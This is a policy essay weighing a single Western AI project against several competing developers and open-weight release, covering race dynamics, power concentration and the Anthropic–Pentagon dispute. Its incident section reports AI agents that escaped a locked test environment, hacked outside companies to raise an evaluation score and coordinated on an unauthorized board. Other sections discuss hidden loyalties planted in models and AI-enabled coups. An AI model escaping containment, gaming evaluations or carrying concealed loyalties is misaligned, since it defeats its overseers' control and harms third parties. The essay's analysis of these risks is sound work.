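The argument that a larger lead gives the leader more time assumes that the country behind will wait. Katzke and Futerman (2024) doubt this in *The Manhattan Trap*, based on the racers' own premises. People who want the United States to race to superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) usually say that whoever builds it first will gain a decisive military advantage. If so, an American project threatens the survival of every rival, including those with nuclear weapons, and those rivals have reason to stop it before it succeeds.

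Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid that danger. The rivals could fail to understand what superintelligence means, but then there would be no one to race. The project could stay secret, which is unlikely given the power plants, chips and researchers it needs. Or China could believe it still had a good chance of winning, but a race that close would leave no time for caution. Strong security doesn't solve the problem either, because it gives China a stronger motive to attack, while weak security lets Chinese spies steal the research and China keep up.

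The same premise makes loss of control more likely. A gradual improvement would give other states time to catch up or interfere, so a decisive advantage probably requires a very sudden improvement. That would also leave the least time to develop methods of control, and methods that work on one generation of systems may fail on a much stronger one. If the project kept control, its few leaders would gain a similar advantage over their own country, which is a separate danger from racing.

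This criticism works well against people who want a single project in order to win, but it is much weaker against those who want one in order to go slowly, since they needn't believe in a decisive advantage. But foreign governments would also have to believe that the project intended to go slowly, which is difficult because the same buildings and chips would serve either purpose.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe how a rival might attack a state's AI project. The rival would start with espionage, then secretly degrade training runs through hackers or insiders, then openly attack the cooling or power supply of data centers, and as a last resort bomb the data centers themselves. They think a "Manhattan Project" in the American desert would be easy to watch by satellite and vulnerable to all of these attacks. Burying it would take three to five times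 as long as building an ordinary data center, and the rival could sabotage it during construction. They therefore expect a stalemate, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which no state dares to bid for dominance.

If they are right, sabotage slows the race even without a merger, and a merger gives the saboteurs a more obvious target. Attacking several companies' data centers that also handle ordinary customers' work would be harder to justify, because it would disrupt commerce and look less like self-defense. Katzke and Futerman also warn that the extreme centralization needed for good security could expose a country's AI development to a single attack.

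However, the stalemate may not be stable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that better surveillance and computer security could make covert sabotage and cyberattacks useless, leaving missiles as the only threat. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites several critics of the scheme, including Wildeford and Delaney ("Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work"). Hendrycks and colleagues themselves say that states would need to maintain the stalemate deliberately, with clear escalation rules and remote data centers.

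The comparison with nuclear deterrence has another weakness. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the more destructive a nuclear war would be, the harder a first strike is to justify, because waiting keeps the peace as long as each side can retaliate. In an AI race, waiting gives no such protection if the rival may cause the same disaster anyway, so expecting a worse disaster does not make states less willing to deploy.

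That conclusion follows only if a state's restraint doesn't affect its rival. Katzke and Futerman argue that it would, because the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and the one left behind gets 0. (Their table, read in the usual order, swaps the last two numbers, which would contradict their text.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one-in-nine chance that its rival will.

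But much depends on the payoffs. If racing alone were worth 9, a state would need a one-in-two chance that its rival would hold back before holding back itself. If it were worth more than 10, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did, a prisoner's dilemma. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) contains a game in which the size of the risk determines which of these two situations the players face. Two players who always develop safely earn 59 each. A player who cuts corners earns 121.6 against a safe opponent and 68 against another corner-cutter, unless a disaster wipes out the winnings. A safe player facing a corner-cutter earns only 5.4.

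At a 30% chance of disaster, two players who both cut corners have an expected payoff of 47.6 each. Both would do better if they both played safe, but neither gains by switching alone. At 70%, a player who cuts corners against a safe opponent can expect 36.5, less than the 59 from playing safe, so a player who trusts the other has no reason to cheat. That incentive to cheat disappears at about 51.5%, but if both players are cutting corners, neither gains by switching alone until the risk reaches about 92%. The exact thresholds are specific to this game, but the pattern suggests that developers may need to agree on how large the danger is before they can trust each other to slow down.

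### Competition on safety, and separate gambles

Competitors can also make each other more careful. Forethought suggests they might examine one another's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and build safer products if customers can tell the difference. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), gives an example from recruitment in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few such messages.

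Amodei calls this a "race to the top" and concedes that it conflicts with slowing down. A leading company has more influence over the others, but its lead also speeds up the field. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's example makes others race toward superintelligence as well as toward better practices, and considers those practices inadequate. Amodei's evidence is also his account of his own company, which makes the mechanism believable but doesn't show that it outweighs the pressure to hurry.

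A more basic objection to having many developers is that each one adds a separate risk of losing control. If each of three projects has an independent 5% chance of losing control of its system, the chance that at least one does is about 14%. Each developer would add to the total risk even if it felt no pressure to race. If a dangerous AI can do damage faster than others can repair it, careful developers cannot make up for a careless one.

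The calculation depends heavily on developers' failures being independent. Developers that train similar models with similar methods will tend to fail in similar ways, so a third one adds less than another 5%. The risk also comes from systems rather than companies, so a single project that trained ten models could run that risk more often than three cautious firms with one model each. Having more developers could also help, because one laboratory that found a reliable method of control, or convincing evidence that a common training method was dangerous, could change what all the others did.

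Suppose each of five projects has a 40% chance of finding such a method. A single project would fail 60% of the time, while all five would fail only about 8%. Having several projects is then much safer than having one if the successful ones share the method in time, but much more dangerous if the others go ahead without it. Sharing would mean giving valuable research to competitors, or at least proving to outsiders that the method works. Merging the projects makes the most sense when a single failure would be irreversible, and less sense while people can still notice and correct failures.

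### What happened when firms tried to slow down

People could still notice and correct the kinds of failures that occurred in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions) escaped a locked testing environment and reached the open internet. They hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). METR, which evaluates frontier models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

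OpenAI, a wealthy developer with specialist security staff, was testing the agents for this kind of ability. It had not released the models' weights, and no outside criminal had chosen the targets. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that similar but less severe incidents happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, which its founders set up to show that careful development could succeed commercially. Control by a few firms did not prevent these incidents.

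These incidents count against the assumption that a developer can choose complete safety whenever it has the time, though they don't show that a monopolist would have failed in the same way. OpenAI and Anthropic were competing closely, and a developer without rivals might have spent another month securing the test environment. The incidents also show the value of outsiders who can raise the alarm. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably caused it, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

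OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some training without waiting for the other to agree. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the break-in forced the company to pause training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares models for release, and a longer hold, until August 28, on its largest planned run. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that it stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

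A frontier firm can therefore stop some of its work for a few weeks without a treaty or a merger, so competition doesn't make every unilateral delay impossible. But the pauses were partial, and they followed incidents that had made the danger obvious and embarrassing. A company would find it much harder to stop for a year because of a danger that hadn't yet appeared. Two weeks is also a small part of a four-month lead over Chinese open-weight models, though it may be a large part of one American company's lead over another.

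The employees' letter "Pacing the Frontier", published on July 28, concerns these longer delays. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,200 people at the leading laboratories signed it, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

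The signatories said that no single laboratory could step back because of "intense competitive pressure". They know that pressure well, but they also have a reason to emphasize it, because it excuses their companies for continuing. They asked for the means to slow down if necessary, which doesn't commit anyone to doing so. The letter is good evidence that people at rival companies share a concern, but much weaker evidence that the companies would accept a delay that hurt their business.

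In September, Amodei went further and argued that developers must slow the growth of their models' capabilities. Besides the July break-in, he worried that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors. He thought an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic immediately committed to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which makes a slowdown easier to verify but doesn't itself slow development. It left limits on speed to agreements between companies and then between governments.

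Having few leading firms did make a quick response easier. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Altman backed the call and promised to adopt the evaluators as well, and that Elon Musk endorsed it. But Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about incidents like July's, which happened during testing inside the company.

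Amodei notes that some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult and need government support. A single project would avoid this obstacle because it could slow down without consulting a competitor. But it would also put the decision closer to the government, and the American government did not want to slow down. President Trump rejected the idea, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. If Washington had controlled a merged project at the time, the executives who wanted to slow down might have had less power to do so.

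China's reaction to Amodei's proposed slowdown supports Forethought's worry about how a rival would interpret Western coordination. Amodei wanted any slowdown to preserve the American lead, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he backed tighter restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times described his proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development, according to Alberto. A newspaper's hostility doesn't show how Beijing would respond to a merger. Still, if a proposal to slow down looked like an attempt at dominance, a national project would probably look worse.

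### Does open release add developers?

Open release greatly increases the number of people who can run and modify a strong model, but few of them can afford to train a stronger one. Most of them therefore don't count as additional teams in the racing model. A university that downloads GLM-5.3, for example, doesn't start competing with Anthropic to build a stronger AI.

The exceptions are organizations that already have the chips but lack the expertise. A government or a large technology company could start from published weights and spend its money on further training, skipping much of the work that had kept it behind. Open models can also write code and generate training examples for later models. If AI takes over more of the research, as Amodei expects, published weights would supply more of the expertise these organizations lack, and compute would be the main remaining barrier.

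Open release can also change the race between existing developers. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when every team's capability is public, the leading team's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by the teams' enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.6 gives a safety level of 0.6. If published weights help the second team halve the gap, safety falls to 0.3. But teams may care less about who wins if they expect the winner to publish its model. If enmity also fell by half, safety would return to 0.6. The effect of openness on racing therefore depends on whether it reduces the lead proportionally more than it reduces enmity.

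Someone who runs a strong model carelessly can lose control of it, even if no new frontier developers emerge. OpenAI could contain its agents in July because they were its own. If a stranger had run a similar swarm on rented servers, OpenAI couldn't have switched it off, and the stranger might not have wanted to. Tse and colleagues reported no substantial evidence of this danger, but the July agents showed that such a swarm is possible, and open-weight models may soon be able to form one.

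## How does concentrating AI concentrate power?

Even an AI system that follows its instructions perfectly is dangerous if a small group gives the instructions and nobody can stop them. The group doesn't need to steal the system, since its members may have every right to use it at first and then use it to make sure nobody can remove them from power.

Forethought expects a merger of the Western AI projects to concentrate power, because the merged project would have no Western competitors, would probably give everyone else less access to advanced AI, and would work more closely with the government.

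### From one project to one center of power

A merged project would have more resources than any of the companies it replaced, and fewer people watching it. Engineers at rival laboratories are among the few outsiders who understand a frontier system well enough to notice problems, and their employers have a commercial reason to publicize them. Competition also pushes companies to show that their models serve users rather than the developer. Customers who suspect that Claude favors Anthropic's interests can switch to ChatGPT, but they couldn't switch if the merged project were the only provider.

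Competition also spreads AI, since a company that wants customers must sell better models sooner and for less money. A private monopolist would still want some sales, but a government-funded project might not need any. Forethought is considering systems far more useful than today's chatbots. If such systems could plan a campaign or prepare a lawsuit better than any human, newspapers, opposition parties and courts without them would be at a serious disadvantage. This is a problem for centralizing AI to prevent misuse, because a limit that keeps a capability from criminals can also keep it from people who would hold the project to account.

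Forethought expects frontier developers to work closely with the US government however many there are. But the government has limited attention and only one president, so each developer will probably be closer to it if there are fewer of them. A single project could then draw on state resources unrelated to AI. The project and the government would also be less independent of each other, so each would be less likely to resist the other.

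### Three routes to a seizure of power

In *AI-enabled coups*, a report published by Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) describe how a small group could use control of AI to seize control of a country. Their argument concerns future systems that surpass the best human experts at skills such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattack. They consider leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials the most likely to attempt a coup, and think one could happen even in an established democracy.

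One way concentrated AI can concentrate power is by replacing people who could refuse orders. A president who wants to stay in office after losing an election needs soldiers to obey him, officials to carry out his orders and technicians to keep everything running. Any of them can resign or call a journalist. If a plot needs 100 people and each has an independent 2% chance of exposing it, the chance that somebody does is about 87%. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only five people, the chance falls to about 10%. Real conspirators don't decide independently, since fear can silence a whole unit and one refusal can encourage others. But an AI workforce that obeys only its leader still removes most of the opportunities to refuse.

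If a single project supplied that workforce, the leader would need to control only one organization. With several suppliers, he would need each one's help, or enough time to replace the unwilling ones. That would slow him down, but it wouldn't stop him if one willing supplier could do the whole job.

Plotters could also build hidden loyalties into AI systems. A rogue executive might train a model to serve the army for years and then obey him instead on a particular day. Testers could easily miss this because they would have to guess what triggers the change. Forethought thinks a single project would make such a loyalty easier to conceal, since fewer independent experts could find it. The damage would also be greater if the army, the police and the tax office all relied on the same model.

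However, more developers means more people who could plant such a loyalty and more places where weights could be stolen. The plotter would usually control only one of the models, though, and the government could use the others to look for the planted loyalty.

Senior people in an AI project or the government could use the strongest model before anyone else had it, without tampering with it, and build up their power until they could stage a coup. A single project would make this easier, because no Western competitor would have a comparable model and there would be no commercial pressure to release the best one. But Davidson and colleagues distinguish concentration between AI projects from concentration within them, and having more competitors does little to prevent concentration within a project. For example, three executives at one of five companies could keep a new model to themselves for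 months, and the other four companies might not know it existed.

### How a lead of a few months can grow

Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, explains why a lead of a few months might be enough to concentrate power. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another for about two years, so their models are fairly interchangeable. If AI greatly accelerates AI research, a lead of the same length will mean a much larger difference in capability.

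If capability doubles every *D* months and the leader is *L* months ahead, the leader is 2^(*L*/*D*) times as capable as the follower. The table illustrates this with a three-month lead. Its numbers are not Cotra's, and they are not a forecast.

| Capability doubles every | Doublings in three months | Leader's capability relative to the follower's |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0.75 | 1.7 times |
| 2 months | 1.5 | 2.8 times |
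| 1 month | 3 | 8 times |
| 2 weeks | 6.5 | About 90 times |

If the follower stays three months behind, the ratio between leader and follower remains constant while the doubling time does, and grows only when the doubling time shortens. If the doubling time suddenly fell from four months to two weeks, the ratio would rise from 1.7 to about 6 after one month, 24 after two and 90 after three. To keep it at 1.7, the follower would have to cut its lag to about ten days.

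It is hard to say how much power a ratio of 90 would give the leader. A company might do 90 times as much research in a day and still have to wait a year for a factory to be built. The follower would also reach the leader's current level in three months, so the leader would have to use its advantage within that time or find a way to stop others from catching up. Competitors could shorten the lead by hiring the leader's staff or copying its published methods. The leader might lengthen it by keeping its best model private, which would prevent competitors from distilling it.

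Cotra thinks that if one company is a few months ahead of its competitors at about the time AI matches human AI researchers, there is a good chance it would quickly develop vastly more powerful systems than theirs. If it sold those systems, the police and the military might depend on the company even for protection against its own AI. If it kept them to itself, it might develop weapons that could threaten the US military. She stresses that all of this depends heavily on how fast AI progress becomes.

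Cotra's argument weakens the case for relying on several firms, because an industry with five developers could end up with one center of power even without mergers. Keeping the firms' capabilities close would prevent that, but Cotra points out that a closer race leaves less room for safety work. She is more interested in rules about what a company may keep for internal use and whom its models obey.

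### Anthropic's refusal

In 2026 the US government made a demand that one of its AI suppliers refused. The case is a useful test of whether having several developers limits the power of the people who use their models.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had always prohibited using it for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not directly see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these limits, which existed only in the contract.

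In the fall of 2025, the department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made new kinds of surveillance possible that existing law did not address. If he was right about the law, a promise to follow it would offer little protection against that surveillance.

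On February 24, 2026, the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic's representatives that he had "many other vendors to choose from" who had never raised such concerns. If they did not agree by 5 p.m. on February 27, he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label Congress created for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that this second threat implied Claude was essential to national security, not a danger to it.

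Anthropic refused, and on February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced the same day that military contractors could not do any business with the company, even on unrelated work. Anthropic responded that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position. A few days later, the department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. On March 4, Under Secretary Emil Michael was still negotiating with Amodei and wrote that they were "very close".

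Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had designated it under two different laws. On August 27, Lin ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for criticizing it. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority found that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national security work, and that the company's good intentions made no difference. The dissenting judge did not think the law covered "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

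Morse (2026) wrote on November 20 that the full appeals court would probably rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

In a memo justifying the department's designation, Michael also raised a concern close to hidden loyalty, describing Claude as a "black box" that might contain "hidden biases or backdoors". The evidence before Lin did not support this worry about Claude in particular. Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the department was using it, and the department and its cloud providers tested each new model before use. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. That is good for Anthropic but not very reassuring about AI suppliers in general, because a loyalty planted during training would not depend on later access to the model.

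### What the other suppliers changed

The availability of other suppliers probably helped protect Anthropic, but it defeated the purpose of the company's refusal. Hegseth could exclude Anthropic because he could replace it. If Claude had been the only capable model, he would have had a much stronger reason to compel Anthropic to provide it.

Anthropic also had many other customers. It says the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in business, but it raised $81.3 billion when it listed on Nasdaq on November 19, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A supplier that depended on the military for most of its income could not have refused so easily.

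Meanwhile, the department had moved about 90% of its classified AI work from Claude to other models by September 10, Michael told reporters (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He mentioned ChatGPT and xAI's Grok as replacements on one military system. He also said that, whatever the merits of the dispute, it had been a mistake to be "solely reliant on one model" because any supplier might fall behind the frontier.

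Davidson and colleagues recommend something similar for a different reason. They want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, to limit the damage a disloyal one could do. But this policy also makes it easier for a government to replace a supplier that objects to an order, so it may not protect citizens from the government.

Refusal blocks a dangerous request only if every capable supplier refuses. If each of four suppliers has an independent 70% chance of refusing, the chance that all four refuse is only 24%. Exposing a hidden loyalty takes only one success. If each supplier has an independent 30% chance of finding and reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 76%. Having more firms is therefore much better for detecting abuses than for withholding the tools to commit them.

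The suppliers' decisions are not really independent, since each can see what happened to Anthropic. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the appeals court's decision puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but the worry is reasonable. Companies with large military contracts have more to lose by refusing, and *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle 2026) describes the military's close ties to OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic.

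Some OpenAI and Google employees did object, filing a brief in their personal capacities in support of Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The brief did not stop the department from replacing Claude, but it shows that people inside a company can dissent publicly even when their employer benefits from staying quiet. If AI eventually does most of their work, fewer people will be in a position to object.

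A contract dispute is still very different from an attempted coup. The department asked only for lawful uses, and Anthropic agreed that operational decisions belong to the military. Several companies also had comparable models at the time. If one had been 90 times ahead, the department might have had to accept that company's terms or take control of it.

### Companies, governments and courts

A state monopoly on superhuman AI could be more accountable than a private one. Hegseth's objection to Anthropic was that "unelected tech executives" should not determine what the armed forces do, and a sole private supplier would have a great deal of influence over that. Voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. The Constitution also restricts the government in ways that it mostly doesn't restrict private companies. When Lin ruled for Anthropic, she relied on two of these restrictions,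 the rights to free speech and due process.

That argument depends on courts and elections working quickly enough. Lin ruled six months after Trump's order. In April the appeals court had refused to suspend the designation, partly because it did not want to manage how the military obtained AI during an active conflict. Even Lin's ruling gave Anthropic only a partial victory because, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) observes, the government "only had to win once".

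Six months is not unusually slow for a court, and the delay did no irreversible harm to the country. But if AI capability doubled every two weeks, it would double 13 times in six months, reaching about 8,000 times its starting level. Elections held every four years would respond even more slowly than the court did.

Anthropic could also sue because it was a separate company with its own money and lawyers. The head of a laboratory inside the Department of Defense could hardly have sued the Secretary of Defense. Court rulings and election results depend on people to carry them out. If a president no longer needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, a judge's order or a lost election might not be enough to remove him.

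Private ownership has different dangers. A company that wanted to seize power would first have to defeat or corrupt a state with an army, whereas a president already commands one. As long as companies and the state remain separate, each can resist the other to some extent. That separation is only partial. In June, a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to switch off two models for every customer. A single project would weaken the separation further by putting the strongest AI and state power under the same leadership.

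### Would power concentrate anyway?

A single project adds less danger if the high cost of frontier training would leave only one developer anyway, but Forethought doubts that cost alone would do so. Suppose advanced AI brings in $100 billion a year and costs each developer $40 billion. Two companies splitting the market equally would each receive $50 billion and make a profit, while three would each receive about $33 billion and lose money, so the market would support two developers. Antitrust law also works against a monopoly, and a government can stay closely involved through ordinary contracts without merging developers.

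But the example assumes that customers divide their money equally between the companies. They have little reason to do so if one company's model is far better, so rapid acceleration is a more serious problem for the baseline than high costs are. With steady progress, a single project would clearly concentrate power more than several firms would. If one firm were instead about to pull far ahead, both options would be monopolies, and a public project with proper oversight might be the less dangerous one.

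### Internal checks

People who favor a single project can also try to design it so that its leaders cannot abuse it. Forethought suggests limiting the project's legal powers, such as by banning it from lobbying or investing in media companies, and requiring it to disclose its capabilities. Outside companies could also adapt the project's models and compete to sell them.

These measures would help, but Forethought thinks they would be easier to reverse than competition, because they would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival". A company that stops serving its customers well loses them to a competitor. But a single project that stopped disclosing its capabilities would face consequences only if someone enforced the disclosure rule, and by then the project might be more powerful than the enforcers. Forethought has not seen a plan it considers nearly robust enough.

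Competition also depends on policy, so the contrast with internal rules is less sharp than that. A government can approve a merger, weaken antitrust enforcement or exclude a supplier, and competition offers little protection against a firm that has pulled far ahead. Internal rules could be the stronger check if changing them required the consent of people outside the project, but that consent matters only while the project's leaders still need those people. A new project would depend on Congress for money, on companies for chips and on thousands of employees for research, and any of them could hold it to its rules by refusing to cooperate. But an AI workforce could replace the employees, and a powerful enough project might no longer need permission from Congress or the chip companies.

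## Does open release actually spread power?

Open release is a different kind of check from a project's internal rules because it gives outsiders copies of the model that they can keep using even if the developer or its government objects.

### What a downloaded copy protects

A developer can raise the price of a closed model, change its answers or withdraw it, but it can't do any of this to a copy of an open model on someone else's computer. Entrepreneur's *Nvidia's Open Weight Letter Is More About AI Sovereignty Than Anything* gives the example of a business that has tested a model on hundreds of its own cases and can keep that exact version, instead of repeating the tests whenever the supplier changes something.

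The political benefit is larger. When the US Commerce Department's order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, a foreign hospital that relied on either model had no say. Hindustan Times' *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* argues that open-weight models end the dependence that lets one government switch off another country's AI overnight. Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* raises a similar concern about people's own governments, which could more easily interfere with access to information if everyone used a few closed services.

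A private copy also leaves fewer records with other people. In January, a federal judge ordered OpenAI to give 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations to news organizations that were suing it, according to the Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese*. OpenAI could do so because the conversations were on its servers. If an opposition party runs a model on its own machines, the developer has no conversations to hand over.

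Outsiders can examine an open-weight model more thoroughly than a closed one, because they can study the weights directly and run the model as often as they like without the developer noticing or interfering. That should make a hidden loyalty easier to find, though nobody can yet use the weights to predict everything a model will do. Scientific American points out that an open-weight release may still leave the training data and development history secret.

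The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* reports that independent testers found several Chinese open-weight models wrote less secure code depending on who the user was. This supports the case for inspection, but inspection can't fix the copies already in use. Chinese companies must also follow Beijing's content rules, so anyone who downloads their models gets the censorship built in during training. A skilled user can probably train some of it away, but most users won't try.

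### The July letter

The best-known recent case for openness is Nvidia's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (July 24, 2026). Its first 25 signatories argued that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure and leaves a few providers in control of critical technology. They admitted that developers can't control weights once they are released, but thought defenders needed models as capable as the attackers'. They asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to give startups and researchers more access to compute.

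Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the leading American models at a fraction of the cost, prompted the letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The Trump administration had been considering action against open models. By August 3, the list of signatories in Microsoft's copy of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) had grown to more than 270, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon.

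Many of the signatories profit from openness. Nvidia sells chips, and Hindustan Times observes that a world of many small AI builders needs chips everywhere. Meta earns its money from advertising, so its open Llama models could undercut competitors at little cost. Cloud companies can rent out computers to run models that somebody else paid to train. OpenAI's signature is more surprising, because two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had grouped it with Anthropic against open-model advocates. But signing committed OpenAI to little, since the letter doesn't require anyone to publish a frontier model.

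Anthropic did not sign, but in a post for the company, Amodei rejected a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agreed that open weights strengthen competition, at least for some uses, and give customers more control. He disputed the claims that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He was especially worried about biology, where a capable model might help someone weaponize a virus quickly while a defense could take years. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and tighter controls on chips and large-scale distillation.

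Anthropic's position also suits its business. Critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, say that rules against open models could entrench the largest companies. Hindustan Times similarly complains that Amodei's remedies favor whoever already owns the compute. Both camps' positions fit their financial interests, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of who is right.

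Amodei thinks the most dangerous model might be one that an authoritarian state trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services. Releasing other models openly would not reveal that model, and might help the state build it.

### Using a model and building the next one

Even the power to use an open-weight model depends on hardware. The Atlantic Council describes new laptops with up to 128 gigabytes of memory that can run models of roughly 120 billion parameters (weights). Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, it would still need 1.4 terabytes, the full memory of about 11 such laptops.

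Most people who want to use the strongest open-weight models will therefore rent computing power, and the company that owns the machines can refuse them. This is still better than having a single supplier, because many companies can host the same public weights and a customer refused by one can try another. The Manhattan Institute notes that competition among hosts also pushes prices toward the cost of computing. theCUBE Research rates open weights highly for keeping control with the user, but warns that users who lack the skill to run a model themselves may give up some of that control when they hire someone else to do it.

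Building the next model requires far more computing power. The largest Chinese training runs used roughly 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, according to Epoch AI estimates in ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, a run of that size would take a university with 100 chips about 16 years and a company with 10,000 chips about two months.

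The university can still adapt a model it downloads, and many people do. Luong's *Two Loops* (2026) counts more than 100,000 models on Hugging Face derived from Alibaba's Qwen. Governments also adapt open models. Of 40 government-backed language-model projects outside the United States and China that disclose their method, 19 start from an existing open-weight model, 17 start from scratch, and 4 do both, according to Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*. More than half of these projects therefore depend at least partly on weights that someone else chose to publish. The Centre for Future Generations warns that if Europe uses Chinese models uncritically, it will replace one dependency with another.

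AI revenue is less widely spread than AI use. Mozilla, which makes open-source software and was among the letter's first signatories, reported in 2026 that open models account for roughly a third of AI use but only 4% of the revenue. If both figures are right, closed models earn about 12 times as much per unit of use. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* attributes a lower figure, 20% of use, to the same report, which would reduce the ratio to six.

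Neither figure measures all AI use. The one-third figure resembles one that Business Standard (2026) traces to OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers can send requests to many companies' models. Open models processed nearly a third of its tokens (small units of text) by late 2025, and their share was still rising in June 2026. OpenRouter's figures exclude people who chat with Claude or ChatGPT in the companies' own apps and organizations that run open models on their own machines. Programmers who shop around for models probably also care more about price than most users do, so a third may well be too high for worldwide use.

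The revenue gap matters because training the next model is expensive. A developer that gives away its weights can still sell access to a hosted version, but so can any other company that hosts the model. The developer must therefore fund the next model through another business, investors or a government, and whoever provides the money may eventually want something in return.

### Who keeps publishing

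Strong open-weight models come largely from China. The investment research firm Sacra estimates that Chinese open models accounted for more than half of usage on OpenRouter by mid-2026 (Asplund, *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*). American companies release open models too, but the Manhattan Institute describes these as voluntary, one-off releases that developers can't plan around.

Chinese companies and their government have several reasons to keep releasing open weights. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) lists international prestige and the chance to undermine American companies' revenue. The Jamestown Foundation adds that improvements by developers around the world help China make up for its shortage of chips. Free weights can also bring in paying customers for other Chinese products, a strategy that *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026)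 compares to Huawei's in telecommunications.

None of these reasons obliges anyone to publish the next model. By April, Alibaba and Z.ai had begun to keep some new models closed because they needed the income, according to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source*. In July, Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that the options went as far as barring public release.

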